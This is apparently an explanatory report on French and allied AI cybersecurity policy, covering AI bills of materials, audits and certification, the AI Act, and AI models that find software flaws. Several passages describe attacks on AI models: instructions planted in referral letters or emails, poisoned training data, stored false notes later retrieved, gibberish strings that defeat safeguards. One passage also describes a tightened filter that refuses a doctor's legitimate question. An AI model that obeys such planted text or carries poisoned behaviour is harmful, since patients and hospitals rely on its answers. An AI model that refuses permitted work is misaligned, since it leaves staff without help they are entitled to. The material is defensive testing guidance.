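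The agencies propose 50 elements in seven groups. The thirteen on models include the name, version, producer, licence, size, training method, a hash of the model file, known weaknesses, and any earlier models it derives from. The ten on datasets include the content, source, collection method, sensitivity, licence and a hash. The two on infrastructure are the software the system needs to run and a link to a list of hardware, if one exists. The other groups cover the list itself, the system as a whole, security measures, and performance.

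Suppose the hospital fills in such a list for a small assistant that answers questions from its documents and can't send email. The assistant uses two models. A small search model, which the hospital has downloaded, finds the passages closest to a question, and a rented language model writes the answer. The entries for the two models might include the following, with all details invented:

| Element | Search model | Language model |
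|---|---|---|
| Version | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Producer | An open-source project | The supplier |
| Derived from | An older open model, version 1.3 | Unknown |
| Hash (SHA-256) | 9f2c…71ab | Unknown |
| Input and output | Text in, numbers out | Text in, text out |
| Source of training data | Web pages collected by a crawler | "Public and licensed data" |
| Licence | Apache, open weights | Commercial contract |
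| Known vulnerabilities | Link to the project's security page | Link to the supplier's security page |

Under infrastructure, the hospital would add the library that loads the search model and the software that runs its document database, with their versions. Under datasets, it could include the fifty test letters with harmless planted instructions, since the elements also cover evaluation data. The number of letters whose instructions the assistant followed would go under security metrics.

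The agencies tell authors to enter "unknown" for the hash when they have no access to the file, which is normal for a rented model. An "unknown" entry is also useful to buyers, because they can ask the supplier about it.

The hospital's own documents fit less well, because the agencies count databases among the components of a system but most of their examples of datasets concern training, fine-tuning and evaluation. A hospital could therefore list its document database in one line without recording where the protocols in it came from. It should record their origin anyway, because a falsified protocol could be dangerous.

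### A compromised library and a poisoned model

The list is most useful when someone discovers that a component is dangerous. Suppose researchers announce that one version of the library that loads the search model contains a backdoor. A hospital with twenty AI systems and no lists would have to examine each one, and might have to ask suppliers what it contains. With up-to-date lists in a standard format, a program can check all twenty against the warning in minutes. It can search for models in the same way. If the older open model turns out to be malicious, the "derived from" line shows that the hospital's search model may have inherited the problem.

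This depends on the list being current. If an administrator updates the library and nobody regenerates the list, the next search gives the wrong answer. Generating the list automatically with every release is safer than filling it in by hand.

The list can't reveal a poisoned model that nobody has reported, even if every line is accurate. An attacker could slip 250 malicious documents into the billion web pages that the search model's makers used for training. The makers, unaware of this, would correctly write that the data came from a web crawl. They would compute the hash after training, so it would correctly identify the poisoned file. The statistical properties of the data wouldn't reveal the attack, because the 250 documents make up only 0.000025% of the total. The security page would have no entry, since nobody would have found the problem.

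A dishonest supplier is harder still to deal with, because it could leave an embarrassing source of data off the list. The list includes its author's digital signature, which proves who signed it and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the contents are true. The buyer needs tests, audits or a contract with penalties to guard against false or incomplete lists.

The agencies write that the list is not enough by itself and that organisations must connect it to other tools, such as vulnerability scanners and security bulletins.

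The group also considered an element for the system's autonomy, which would help to assess the damage from a compromise. It recognised that autonomy is relevant to cybersecurity but decided against a separate element, noting that jurisdictions may deal with autonomy differently, including through safety requirements. Writing by consensus therefore left out something important. If the hospital later lets its assistant send emails, the list will probably show a new connection to the mail system, but no element specifically covers whether a person approves each message. The hospital can add this itself, because the elements are only a minimum.

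The elements are also voluntary. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a note by the American law firm Morgan Lewis, suggests that they could help companies meet some of their obligations under the EU's AI Act. That gives suppliers selling in Europe some reason to adopt them.

### The G7 declaration of May 2026

Two weeks after the SBOM came out, ANSSI hosted the working group's plenary meeting in Paris. In its declaration of 27 May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) set four priorities for the French presidency: quantum-resistant cryptography, AI, telecommunications, and the security of small and medium-sized businesses.

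The agencies want a shared understanding of the risks "from and to" advanced AI systems. They warn that attackers use language models and target AI systems through poisoning, software supply chain compromises and data theft. They suggest that international standards could give countries a common approach to securing models, and that AI's growing ability to find vulnerabilities makes it more important to patch the most critical ones first.

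The declaration's passage on AI adds little to what ANSSI had already published and sets no deadline. Countries can use regulation, policies or guidance "as appropriate", so each can continue as before. The declaration matters more as a sign of agreement, since the United States, Japan and the European members of the G7 don't regulate AI in the same way.

The passage on small businesses may be more useful to buyers of AI, although it covers technology in general. The agencies expect vendors to secure the products they sell, and want responsibility for each risk to fall on those best able to address it. The 2023 guidelines contain the same principle. A dental practice with an AI booking assistant can't inspect the model, so it needs a product that is already secure.

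The group planned a second meeting for autumn 2026, before the United States takes over its presidency for 2027. In September, it followed up on another priority with a call to action on cryptography, according to ANSSI's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition* (2026).

### Guidance that France did not sign

Some important allied guidance on AI comes from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Agencies from these five countries wrote the May 2026 joint guidance on AI agents. NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) lists six agencies as authors. ANSSI is not one of them, and NCSC-NZ gives no reason.

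A French organisation that uses AI agents should still read the guidance, which covers both attacks on agents and the risks from an agent's own behaviour. Those risks fall partly outside ANSSI's usual remit.

In June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies issued a call to action on the most advanced AI models (NCSC-NZ, *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action*). Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber* (2026) reports that officials expected these models to greatly increase attackers' capabilities and wanted urgent action. ANSSI did not join this statement either.

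These absences don't show that France disagrees. The G7 declaration, which ANSSI had helped negotiate a month before the call to action, expresses similar concerns, and three of the Five Eyes countries belong to the G7. Likewise, no American agency signed the joint risk analysis that ANSSI led.

### Whether developers changed anything

It is hard to find good evidence that any of these texts changed what developers do. When the guidelines came out in 2023, Claire W promised in *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI* that the NCSC and CISA would review them regularly, and asked for feedback on how organisations had applied them. The agencies do not seem to have published any results from that feedback. The Australian copy still lists its original date as its last update.

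The guidelines' influence on other guidance is easier to see than their effect on programmers. ANSSI referred to them in its 2024 guide, and the G7 agencies listed them as a reference in their SBOM document. These references show that agencies read each other's work, but not that programmers now work differently.

There are small signs of use. Campus Cyber has produced an implementation guide, though it leaves out agents. The OpenRegTech project's *G7 SBOM for AI* translates the G7 elements into a vocabulary that software can process. It is an early tool, at version 0.1.0, and its existence doesn't mean that any supplier has used it to produce a list.

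Even with better data, it would be difficult to tell whether the 2023 guidelines changed what companies do. The companies that contributed to them may already have been testing their models before release or publishing hashes. If they do so today, the guidelines may only have described their existing practice.

The SBOM is the most likely to give a clear answer, because anyone can see whether a product comes with one. Researchers could count how many of the hundred most downloaded open models have an SBOM with the G7 elements, then repeat the count a year later. Buyers could speed up adoption by refusing to sign contracts without one. A ministry buying for all public hospitals would have much more bargaining power with a large AI company than a single hospital would.

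## Testing and certifying AI systems

A bill of materials can list the models in the hospital's assistant, but it doesn't show how the assistant behaves under attack, so the hospital has to test that. ANSSI's 2024 guide recommends testing a system's security (R23) and the quality of its answers (R24) before release.

### What to test before release

R23 lists four kinds of test, two of which would suit any business application. In a standard penetration test, auditors attack the web servers, the database and the orchestrator, the software that passes data between the model and everything else. If they find the hospital's document database open to the internal network with its default password, they can copy all 40,000 patients' letters without querying the model. The second kind checks the organisation's own code for developers' mistakes. For example, the assistant might accept the user's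 group from the browser without checking it, so a finance clerk could edit that value and gain a clinician's access.

Automated attacks on the model are specific to AI. A tool sends many hostile inputs and scores the replies. ANSSI mentions adversarial attacks, where the attacker crafts an input to make the model fail, and model extraction, where the attacker sends many queries and trains a copy on the replies. It refers readers to three free collections of tools, including Microsoft's Responsible AI Toolbox. A hospital that rents its model can leave testing for extraction to the supplier and concentrate on instructions hidden in emails and documents. It should first check that its contract allows hostile testing, and it should add its own attacks because developers can train a model to resist published ones.

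ANSSI reserves manual tests for more sophisticated attack scenarios. An auditor testing a hospital's AI assistant might send a referral letter that makes it file a false note, wait for the note to enter the document database, and then ask a question, as a nurse would, that retrieves it. A tool that tries one message at a time would miss this. Because expert time is expensive, auditors should work backwards from the outcomes the hospital considers unacceptable, such as letters leaking out of the hospital or a false dose reaching a ward.

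In R24, ANSSI recommends performance and quality tests on the answers. The recommendation is a single sentence, and ANSSI excludes the business performance of models from the guide's scope, so the hospital has to find its own method and pass mark. Its pharmacists could write 300 questions with answers in the signed protocols, plus 50 that the protocols don't answer, to which the assistant should reply that it has no answer. They should set the pass mark beforehand and weight errors by the harm they could do, because a score of 98% on the 300 questions would still leave six wrong answers, and six wrong doses would be a clear failure.

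The two kinds of testing affect each other. If auditors get a dangerous answer from the assistant and developers tighten a filter in response, the assistant may start refusing a doctor's legitimate question about overdoses. The hospital should therefore repeat the business tests after every security fix. ANSSI adds that organisations can run functional tests regularly after release to catch malfunctions early. A sudden drop in the score could also be the first sign that someone has falsified a protocol.

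R23 is loosely worded. ANSSI writes that the tests "can be" of these four kinds, so an organisation could run one penetration test on its web server and claim to have followed the recommendation. That test would not cover the most likely attack on an assistant that reads outside email.

### What an ANSSI-qualified auditor can attest

According to ANSSI, specialised teams trained in the particular features of AI systems should carry out the security audit, and organisations can use auditors with its PASSI qualification. PASSI is for providers of information security audits and covers audits of architecture, configuration, source code, and organisational and physical security, as well as penetration tests. The first two kinds of test in R23 require these skills. An auditor who has them may still not know how to attack a language model, so the hospital should ask for separate evidence of that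 ability, such as earlier work on similar systems.

ANSSI qualifies the auditor but does not approve the systems that the auditor examines. A hospital that commissions an audit receives a dated report on what the auditors tried and what they found. A supplier that advertises an audit "by an ANSSI-qualified provider" has therefore not disclosed the result. A buyer should ask to see the report and check which version the auditors tested, how many days they had, whether they could see the system's settings, and whether they came back to test the repairs.

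### INESIA

Few organisations can thoroughly test the large model that their AI system is built on. France has given this kind of work to INESIA, its national institute for the evaluation and security of AI. According to LNE (2025), the national testing laboratory, Clara Chappaz, then secretary of state for AI and digital affairs, inaugurated the institute on 31 January 2025. ANSSI says the government announced the institute at the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February.

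INESIA's four members are ANSSI, Inria, LNE and PEReN. The SGDSN and the economy ministry's Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE) steer it. Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* explains that INESIA has no legal personality and that its launch created no new entity. The four members had already worked together on the subject for more than a year. Using existing bodies let them start quickly, without a new law or building. But INESIA can't hire staff or sign contracts in its own name, and outsiders will find it hard to tell how much the state spends on it or who is responsible for late results.

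The Prime Minister presented INESIA as a European first in the foreword to the Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025). The United Kingdom had opened its own institute in 2023, so the claim could hold only within the European Union, if at all. *After ChatGPT*, a December 2024 review of France's AI strategy, had already described France as the only EU member state in the international network of AI safety institutes, which implied that France already had such an institute. INESIA gave a name and a common direction to work that was already under way.

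LNE lists three missions for INESIA: evaluating the reliability and performance of AI models, securing advanced models, and supporting regulation. INESIA's funding comes at least partly from France 2030, the state's investment programme. In September 2026, Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the security and reliability of AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). This programme covers much the same subject and also belongs to France 2030, but Inria runs it under its own mission to manage national digital research programmes, so the €13.5 million is not part of INESIA's budget.

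ANSSI's exact share of INESIA's work is hard to establish. LNE assigns the three missions to the institute as a whole, and ANSSI lists INESIA's development among its own lines of work on AI. ANSSI is connected to INESIA both as a member and through its parent body, the SGDSN. The second mission is the most natural fit for ANSSI, because the other members bring different skills. LNE has measured AI systems for more than 15 years and reports over 1,500 evaluations in language processing, image processing and robotics. For the hospital's assistant, LNE could measure how often the model gives a wrong dose without interference, while ANSSI could test how easily an attacker can make it do so. The hospital needs to know both, so it would be useful for a single institute to combine the two measurements.

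### Joint tests with other institutes

INESIA is France's contribution to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began as a network of AI safety institutes. France took part in the network's second and third joint tests, both in 2025.

Singapore led the second exercise, in February 2025. The institute was still new, so France's part in the exercise probably owed more to the members' earlier work than to the institute itself. The participants tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including French, Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts in five categories: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to defeat the model's safeguards. Human reviewers and a language model judged the replies. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and the language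 model judged some cases less reliably than others.

If the prompts were evenly spread, each combination of language and category had about 120, which is enough to notice a large weakness but not a rare one. A model that passed all 120 could still have had a true failure rate of about 2.5%. A French organisation should run hostile tests in French, and in any other language its users write in, even if the supplier has good results in English. If a language model scores the replies, people should check a sample of its scores in each language.

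The third exercise concerned agents. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led one on cybersecurity. The participants ran open and closed models on tasks from public benchmarks, but they were more interested in learning how to test agents than in the scores. An agent's result depends on its tools, the number of steps it may take and how testers count partial successes, so two institutes that make different choices can get different results for the same model. Common methods are useful for this reason, but buyers cannot use the exercise to choose between products.

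### How ANSSI certifies a security product

Certification begins with a security target, a document in which the developer states what the product protects, against which attackers and under what conditions. An approved laboratory then tries to show that the product doesn't meet these claims. Any resulting certificate covers one specific version of the product.

A developer can choose between two main routes to certification. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard, the laboratory studies the product's design and, at the higher levels, how and where the developer builds it. The CSPN is a lighter French scheme in which the laboratory attacks the product within a fixed, fairly short time. The EUCC, a European scheme based on the Common Criteria, is now replacing the national versions. ANSSI issued its first two EUCC certificates on 31 March 2025, after obtaining authorisation for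 the scheme's high level.

A certificate covers only what the security target describes, so buyers have to read that document. A certified firewall, for example, may have been tested only on its filtering and not on the page administrators use to control it.

### What changes when the product contains a learned model

ANSSI extended certification to a new technology in October 2025, when it certified its first two products with quantum-resistant cryptography. Although the mathematics was new, the laboratory's task was familiar because a published standard fixes the correct output for every key and message. No such standard exists for an AI model that detects attacks. Its developer trained it on examples of attacks and harmless activity, and nobody wrote down the rule it applies, so a laboratory can only measure how often the model is right on a sample.

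A laboratory result may not apply to the buyer's network. Suppose a detection tool catches 95% of attacks in the laboratory and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless events. A customer with a million events a day, ten of them malicious, would get about 1,000 false alarms and nine or ten real ones, so less than 1% of the alerts would be genuine. The ratio could be much worse on a busier or more unusual network. An attacker can also buy the same tool and adjust the malware until the tool raises no alarm.

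In its definition of AI cybersecurity, ANSSI notes that anyone who compromises the training data compromises the trained model, and therefore the system in production. A laboratory that examines only the finished product could miss such a compromise. It would need access to the vendor's training site and data records. Such visits fit more easily into a Common Criteria evaluation than into a CSPN evaluation, whose main attraction is its short duration.

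How serious these problems are depends on how vendors build their products. To study this for ANSSI's *L'IA au service de la détection*, ANSSI and the consultancy Wavestone met 18 vendors of tools that detect attacks and help respond to them, ranging from French companies such as HarfangLab and Gatewatcher to Microsoft and Darktrace. The vendors use two kinds of AI. *Predictive AI* looks for unusual user behaviour, odd network traffic and malicious files, and ranks alerts by urgency. *Generative AI* helps analysts handle the alerts, for example by writing database queries or drafting incident reports. Vendors are also increasingly using it, instead of predictive AI, to decide whether an alert is a real incident.

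Of the 18 vendors, 16 develop their own predictive models, mostly with open-source libraries. This helps certification because the vendor can show a laboratory the model, the data and the training process. Ten host these models at least partly in the cloud, where they can run larger models on more data. Vendors of tools that protect individual computers put small models on those computers, which gives a laboratory a complete product to test.

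Generative AI is much harder to certify. The vendors rely on language models made by other companies, and at the time of the study they preferred to send data to a model on its maker's servers, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. ANSSI and Wavestone rate control over data as weak in this arrangement and strong only when the customer hosts the model. The vendors write careful prompts and add the customer's information through retrieval-augmented generation. They do not retrain the models, because new ones soon make a retrained version obsolete and the gain hardly justifies the cost. A laboratory can examine the prompts but not the model, which its maker may replace soon after the evaluation.

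The vendors gave similar responses when asked about leaks, invented answers, replies that vary and corrupted models. They say they improve their prompts, check the results, choose where to host the model and limit what they send to it. The study is good evidence of how vendors build their tools, but it relies on their own descriptions, and neither ANSSI nor Wavestone measured how well the products detect attacks.

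One solution would be to certify only products with a fixed model that the vendor or customer hosts. This would keep the certificate meaningful, but buyers would get weaker models that quickly become outdated. A better solution is to treat the language model as untrusted and certify the software around it. The laboratory would assume that the model can output anything, then check that the product still can't delete a log, close an alert or reconfigure a firewall without an analyst's approval. The certificate would remain valid when the model changed, but it wouldn't cover the quality of the model's advice.

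ANSSI has not yet settled on a public method for certifying products that use AI. La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026) reported on 25 August that ANSSI was receiving many requests to assess products and systems with AI. It had issued a call for tenders for a second opinion on its approach to future evaluations, involving a working group called Sepia. The call suggests that ANSSI has an approach but isn't yet confident enough to rely on it. It is sensible to ask outsiders to criticise a method before laboratories start charging for it. Meanwhile, a vendor can obtain a certificate for the conventional parts of a product, such as encryption or access control, and a buyer may wrongly assume that it covers the AI.

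### What the AI Act requires, and when

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must make these systems resilient against people who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against poisoned data, poisoned components such as pre-trained models, inputs designed to mislead the model, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. An organisation that had followed R19, R20, R23 and R25 of the 2024 guide would have made good progress towards these measures.

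Whether an AI system is high-risk depends on how it is used. The hospital's assistant is probably not high-risk if it only helps staff find documents and sort mail, but it would be if the hospital used it to decide which emergency patients to treat first, a use listed in Annex III of the Act.

These duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission's Digital Omnibus package proposed a delay whose length would depend on when technical standards were ready. Negotiators reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026 and, according to ACPR (2026), France's banking and insurance supervisor, chose a fixed date of 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Fixed dates help companies plan, but the duties will apply even if the standards are late, and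 providers would then have to decide for themselves what an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity is.

Providers of most Annex III systems may assess their own compliance, so the Act will not require laboratory testing for every high-risk system. Providers still have a reason to seek testing voluntarily, because a system certified under a recognised European cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers them. A scheme suited to AI would therefore be commercially valuable, which puts some time pressure on ANSSI to finish its work on methods.

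The largest general-purpose models come under separate rules, which the Omnibus did not postpone. Their providers must carry out adversarial testing and adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The Commission enforces these rules, not national authorities, so a French ministry worried about such a model should not expect ANSSI to inspect it under the AI Act. *ENISA teste Mythos 5 et GPT‑6 Astra, premiers contrôles AI Act* (Levy, 2026) reported in September that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing models by Anthropic and OpenAI under the Act. The report is weak evidence because it comes from a small news site, but it is consistent with this division of powers.

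In France, sector authorities inspect high-risk AI systems, and ANSSI helps them with cybersecurity. If a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan, its supervisor can ask ANSSI whether the protection against poisoning is adequate, but ANSSI can't fine the bank under the Act. This keeps the decision with people who understand lending, but many authorities may ask for the same few specialists at the end of 2027. INESIA, whose mission includes supporting regulation, could reduce this demand if its members use the delay to write test methods that the authorities can apply themselves. France has already done some preparation. According to *After ChatGPT*, it coordinates the only project designed to prepare EU testing facilities to check compliance with the Act.

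### What a passed test is worth

Suppose the hospital's staff ask the assistant 2,000 questions a day. Pharmacists check its answers to 1,000 real questions chosen at random and find no errors. With 95% confidence, the error rate is below about 0.3%, or six wrong answers a day. To show that the assistant makes fewer than one error a year, the hospital would need to check almost 2.2 million answers without finding a mistake, which no hospital could do by hand. The hospital can reasonably use the test to reject a bad assistant, but not to justify removing the links to the signed protocols.

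Security tests give less assurance than this calculation suggests, because it assumes that the test questions resemble the ones that will come later. An attacker looks for a message the testers did not try. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible messages of 100 words, and a million automated attacks would cover practically none of them. Nearly all these messages are gibberish, but testers can't ignore them, because researchers have broken through models' safeguards with strings that look like gibberish.

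The testers' effort is more informative than the number of attacks that failed. A manager can use a statement such as "Two experienced auditors had ten days and full access to the settings, and could not get a patient's letter out." Laboratories working under the Common Criteria similarly rate attacks by the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment they require. The hospital can compare the testers' effort with what the attackers in its risk analysis could manage. Ten days of expert work is probably beyond a vengeful employee, but not beyond a criminal group that expects a large ransom. The comparison becomes outdated when attackers get better tools, even if the assistant stays the same.

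Auditors can be much more certain about the ordinary software around the model than about the model itself. If the program that sends email refuses every message without a secretary's approval, an auditor can read that code and test each way of reaching it. The number of possible prompts doesn't matter, because no output from the model can remove the check. This is another reason to rely on R9 and R27 for the most serious risks and test the model for the remaining ones.

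Updates limit the value of a pass in a different way. The changes that reopen the risk analysis also call for new tests. Repeating every test each time would be too expensive, so the hospital could match the tests to the change:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| The supplier releases a new model version | Automated attacks, business tests, and manual tests of searching and sending |
| The hospital changes a filter or the assistant's standing instructions | Automated attacks and business tests |
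| The assistant gets a new connection or power | Penetration and code tests of the connection, then manual tests |
| Clerks add documents | The regular business tests |
| Nothing changes for a year | Manual tests with the latest attack techniques |

The automated attacks are most useful here for comparing versions. If the old version followed planted instructions in 2 of 200 emails and the new one in 12, chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in a hundred times. The hospital has good grounds to refuse the new version, although neither figure measures how well the assistant would resist a determined attacker.

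The hospital can refuse the new version only if the contract requires the supplier to keep the old one available. If the supplier insists on switching everyone on the same day, the hospital can stop the assistant from sending email the evening before, and allow it again once the new version has passed its tests.

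## Preparing for AI that finds software flaws and attacks cryptography

In its February 2026 threat synthesis, ANSSI wrote that there was no proven case of attackers exploiting a zero-day flaw that a generative AI model had discovered. A zero-day is a software flaw that is unpublished or has no patch when attackers use it. ANSSI doubted AI's ability to find such flaws partly because, in tests of about fifty models, only three produced a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw), and only after many hours.

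ANSSI's two sources for the statement dated from April and July 2025, which was already old for such a fast-moving subject. The agency also mentioned signs of progress, such as XBOW, an AI system that scans web applications without human help and had submitted hundreds of vulnerabilities by June 2025 to programmes that pay for such reports. The lack of a proven case was weak evidence anyway, since an exploit, like a phishing email, rarely shows whether a model was involved.

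### What Mythos showed

Two months after the synthesis, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it considered too good at finding and exploiting flaws to release to the public. Campus Cyber's *Mythos and Other Frontier Models* (2026) collects the first evidence. Software makers released patches for flaws found with AI, including some in the Firefox browser. One American security company with access to Mythos estimated that three weeks of using it matched a year of human penetration testing. The UK AI Security Institute tested the model and confirmed a significant improvement. CybelAngel's *What does Claude Mythos Mean for Enterprise Cybersecurity?* puts its success rate at 73% on expert-level security challenges, which no model had completed before April 2025. In June, Euronews' *L’IA d’Anthropic perce des systèmes classifiés US en quelques heures* (2026) reported that Mythos had found flaws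 in classified American systems within hours.

The French AI and Digital Council (CIANum), an advisory body, was more sceptical. Its *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that the British institute had shown Mythos exploiting systems with weak security, which is weaker evidence about well-defended ones. It also notes that in 2019 OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release, then released it six months later. Campus Cyber complained that almost everything known about Mythos came from Anthropic and its partners, with no independent European check. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the publicity, but the Firefox patches fixed real flaws.

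These discoveries undermined ANSSI's reasoning, since a model that finds flaws for Firefox's developers could also find them for an attacker. They did not strictly contradict ANSSI's statement, because defenders made the discoveries and the software makers fixed the flaws. Campus Cyber's experts expected freely downloadable models of similar ability within six to ten months, possibly by the end of 2026.

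### Strubel's answers to parliament

ANSSI's director general, Vincent Strubel, told a parliamentary inquiry on 30 April that the agency had no access to the AI model Mythos and was relying on indirect accounts, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2026). He saw the model as a milestone in predictable progress rather than a break with the past. He said other developers were already reaching similar levels and the next models would go further.

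Strubel thought that Mythos could credibly help an attacker find and exploit flaws, but that a person still had to understand the target's network and put the steps together. His view of the need for a person has held up less well than his view of Mythos's usefulness, since by November attackers were using the Artex framework to automate several consecutive stages of real intrusions.

The inquiry's chair asked whether ANSSI would change its certification rules to include AI-assisted testing. Strubel agreed that certification had to take account of AI, but said this would not be enough. He said developers should also use AI while they write software, so that fewer flaws reach customers. He suggested that a future European law might require an AI analysis of every digital product before it goes on sale. A single analysis would soon be out of date because a newer model may find flaws that an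 older one missed, so the law would need to require repeated scans. Strubel noted that such a law could also make European manufacturers dependent on whoever supplies the best tools, though he expected European developers to catch up quickly.

Strubel was more pessimistic about the number of flaws. The number published each year had grown by an average of 18% a year for five years, to about 50,000, a rate at which it doubles in just over four years. He said the race to patch them was lost in advance, even without AI. Most organisations don't know exactly which software they run, and he remarked that buyers can't trace a piece of software to its components the way they can trace a sausage back to the pig.

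On 13 May he told the defence committee that patching every flaw instantly was an illusion, and he proposed instead building systems that can tolerate a flaw for a while (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 67*, 2026).

### A patch shows attackers where the flaw is

CIANum expects attackers to use AI to analyse patches. A patch changes the faulty part of a program, so anyone can see where the fault was by comparing the old and new versions.

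Suppose the hospital from the earlier examples runs an appointment portal. Its supplier publishes a patch with a single change, which makes the portal check that an appointment belongs to the person asking before showing it. An attacker who compares the two versions sees that the old one lacks this check. On any unpatched portal, a patient can log in, change the appointment number in the web address and read someone else's appointment. The attacker then only has to search the internet for hospitals that still run the old version.

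Most real patches are harder to read than this, and many suppliers publish only the finished program, not its source code. Working out the flaw used to take a skilled person, which gave defenders time. AI can speed up both the comparison and the writing of the exploit. One of ANSSI's two sources from 2025 is an early example. In it, the security firm Platform Security describes using AI to write a working exploit for a known flaw before anyone had published one.

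If the hospital installs patches after 14 days and an attacker needs ten days to understand each one, the hospital is exposed for four days. If AI cuts the attacker's work to one day, the exposure rises to 13 days. With AI, analysing patches also takes so little effort that it becomes worthwhile even for obscure products, such as laboratory software that few attackers would have studied by hand.

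Many organisations take much longer than 14 days. At the May hearing, the deputy Antoine Valentin quoted ANSSI's finding that, at the end of 2025, more than 6,200 systems in France still had flaws that had been public since 2023 or 2024. Another deputy, Patricia Lemoine, raised the April attack on ANTS, the agency that issues identity documents. A security expert claimed to have reported two critical flaws to ANTS well before the attack, one of which was still open a week after it. Strubel replied that the state's main difficulty is correcting flaws, not finding them.

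The minutes contain two versions of a statistic on the speed of attacks. Strubel said that attackers exploit about 30% of published flaws within 24 hours, which would mean about 15,000 flaws a year. Valentin said that of the flaws exploited in 2025, 29% were exploited on or before the day they were published. Valentin's version is much more plausible, because attackers never use most published flaws. It also includes attacks that came before publication, which faster patching could not have prevented.

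### When patches arrive faster than staff can install them

In May, Campus Cyber warned that within three to six months AI would uncover a wave of zero-day flaws that had gone unnoticed for years in old systems, including banking and industrial ones, and that smaller waves would follow. It expected more attacks to succeed, including on critical systems, because neither software makers nor their customers could keep up with the patches.

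A moderate increase in patches can overwhelm a team. Suppose the hospital's technicians can test and install 40 patches a week and usually receive 30. If AI doubles that number to 60, the backlog grows by 20 a week. After ten weeks, 200 patches are waiting, and a new one would wait five weeks. The hospital therefore has to handle urgent patches first.

Installing every update automatically would clear the backlog, but an update can itself be faulty or malicious. Shortly before the 2024 Olympics, a faulty update to a widely used security product paralysed millions of computers worldwide. Attackers have also planted malicious code in open-source components such as Axios, which organisations could then install with an update. Campus Cyber suggests that staying on an older version for a short time is sometimes safer.

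ANSSI's public advice on patching under this pressure comes mostly from Strubel's two hearings and is rather general. He recommends defence in depth (several layers of protection, so that one failure is not enough for an attack to succeed) and better software from the start. The G7 declaration of May adds that the most critical flaws should be fixed first. None of this advice covers how quickly a hospital, for example, should patch or what it should do if twenty urgent warnings arrive on the same day.

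Campus Cyber is more practical. It recommends that organisations:

- update their map of critical systems and the software these depend on;
- rank patches by whether an attacker could actually reach the flaw;
- limit how far an intruder can move through the network;
- use AI to sort warnings, test patches and look for flaws in their own code, under human supervision and preferably with European or open-source models;
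- hold a two- to three-hour exercise in which about twenty zero-days appear at once in a critical application exposed to the internet.

The exercise is probably the best place to start, because managers must decide in advance who may switch off a service. The hospital's appointment portal could go offline for a day while patients telephone instead, but the system that sends laboratory results to the wards could not. The hospital would patch the portal within hours or disconnect it, but might wait a week to patch a program on an isolated machine.

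One way to tolerate a flaw is to limit where an intruder can go. If the portal can request only one patient's appointments at a time from a separate database, an attacker who takes over the portal can't immediately copy all 40,000 patients' letters. This separation works before a patch exists, whether a person or a model found the flaw. But it takes longer to build than a patch takes to install, so the hospital has to build it before a wave of flaws arrives.

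CIANum suggests that companies also create a permanent team that uses AI to find and fix flaws. This suits a bank that writes its own software. A small hospital would do better to demand the same work from its suppliers, since it usually can't fix their code itself.

### Europe's limited access to the strongest models

Anthropic at first shared Mythos with about 40 organisations, almost all of them American, according to the council. The original partners were eleven companies and other organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and the Linux Foundation. They had at least three months to strengthen their products before any wider release. Their European customers benefited indirectly from using the patched products, but French software makers outside the group did not get this extra time to secure their own.

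According to ActuIA's *Claude Mythos*, the European Union was also left out of an early briefing on Mythos for the American and British central banks. The article contrasts Britain's ability to test models itself with the EU's reliance on legal duties for developers, and notes that France's institute, INESIA, lacked a scope comparable to that of its British counterpart.

Access could also end suddenly. On 12 June the American government ordered Anthropic to disable the newer Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, citing national security after the discovery of a possible way around their safeguards. Anthropic complied but publicly disputed the decision (Baba Aissa, *Coup de tonnerre*, 2026). The Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, in *Dependance Day ?* (2026), describes the cut-off for non-Americans as a real example of the "kill switch" that Europeans had feared, and urges every organisation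 to keep its risk analysis up to date. The United States later lifted the restrictions, but a company that relies on one of these models to sort its security warnings should still know how it would manage without it for a month.

Some French critics worried more about using Mythos than about lacking access to it. Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, told a parliamentary inquiry that the army should not let Mythos scan its code, because the resulting dependence would be nearly impossible to reverse. According to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France*, he also claimed that Mistral's own models could find the same vulnerabilities, a claim that would benefit his company. In *Mythos, l'ENISA et la souveraineté numérique*, Lemoine asked the government in June which limits it would set on what a foreign model may examine.

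France could reasonably let ANSSI test Mythos on public software and invented networks to learn what attackers could do with it, since this can be done without revealing any secrets. It could also reasonably forbid using Mythos to scan the army's code unless the model runs on machines that the army controls, because the list of flaws would itself be valuable to an enemy.

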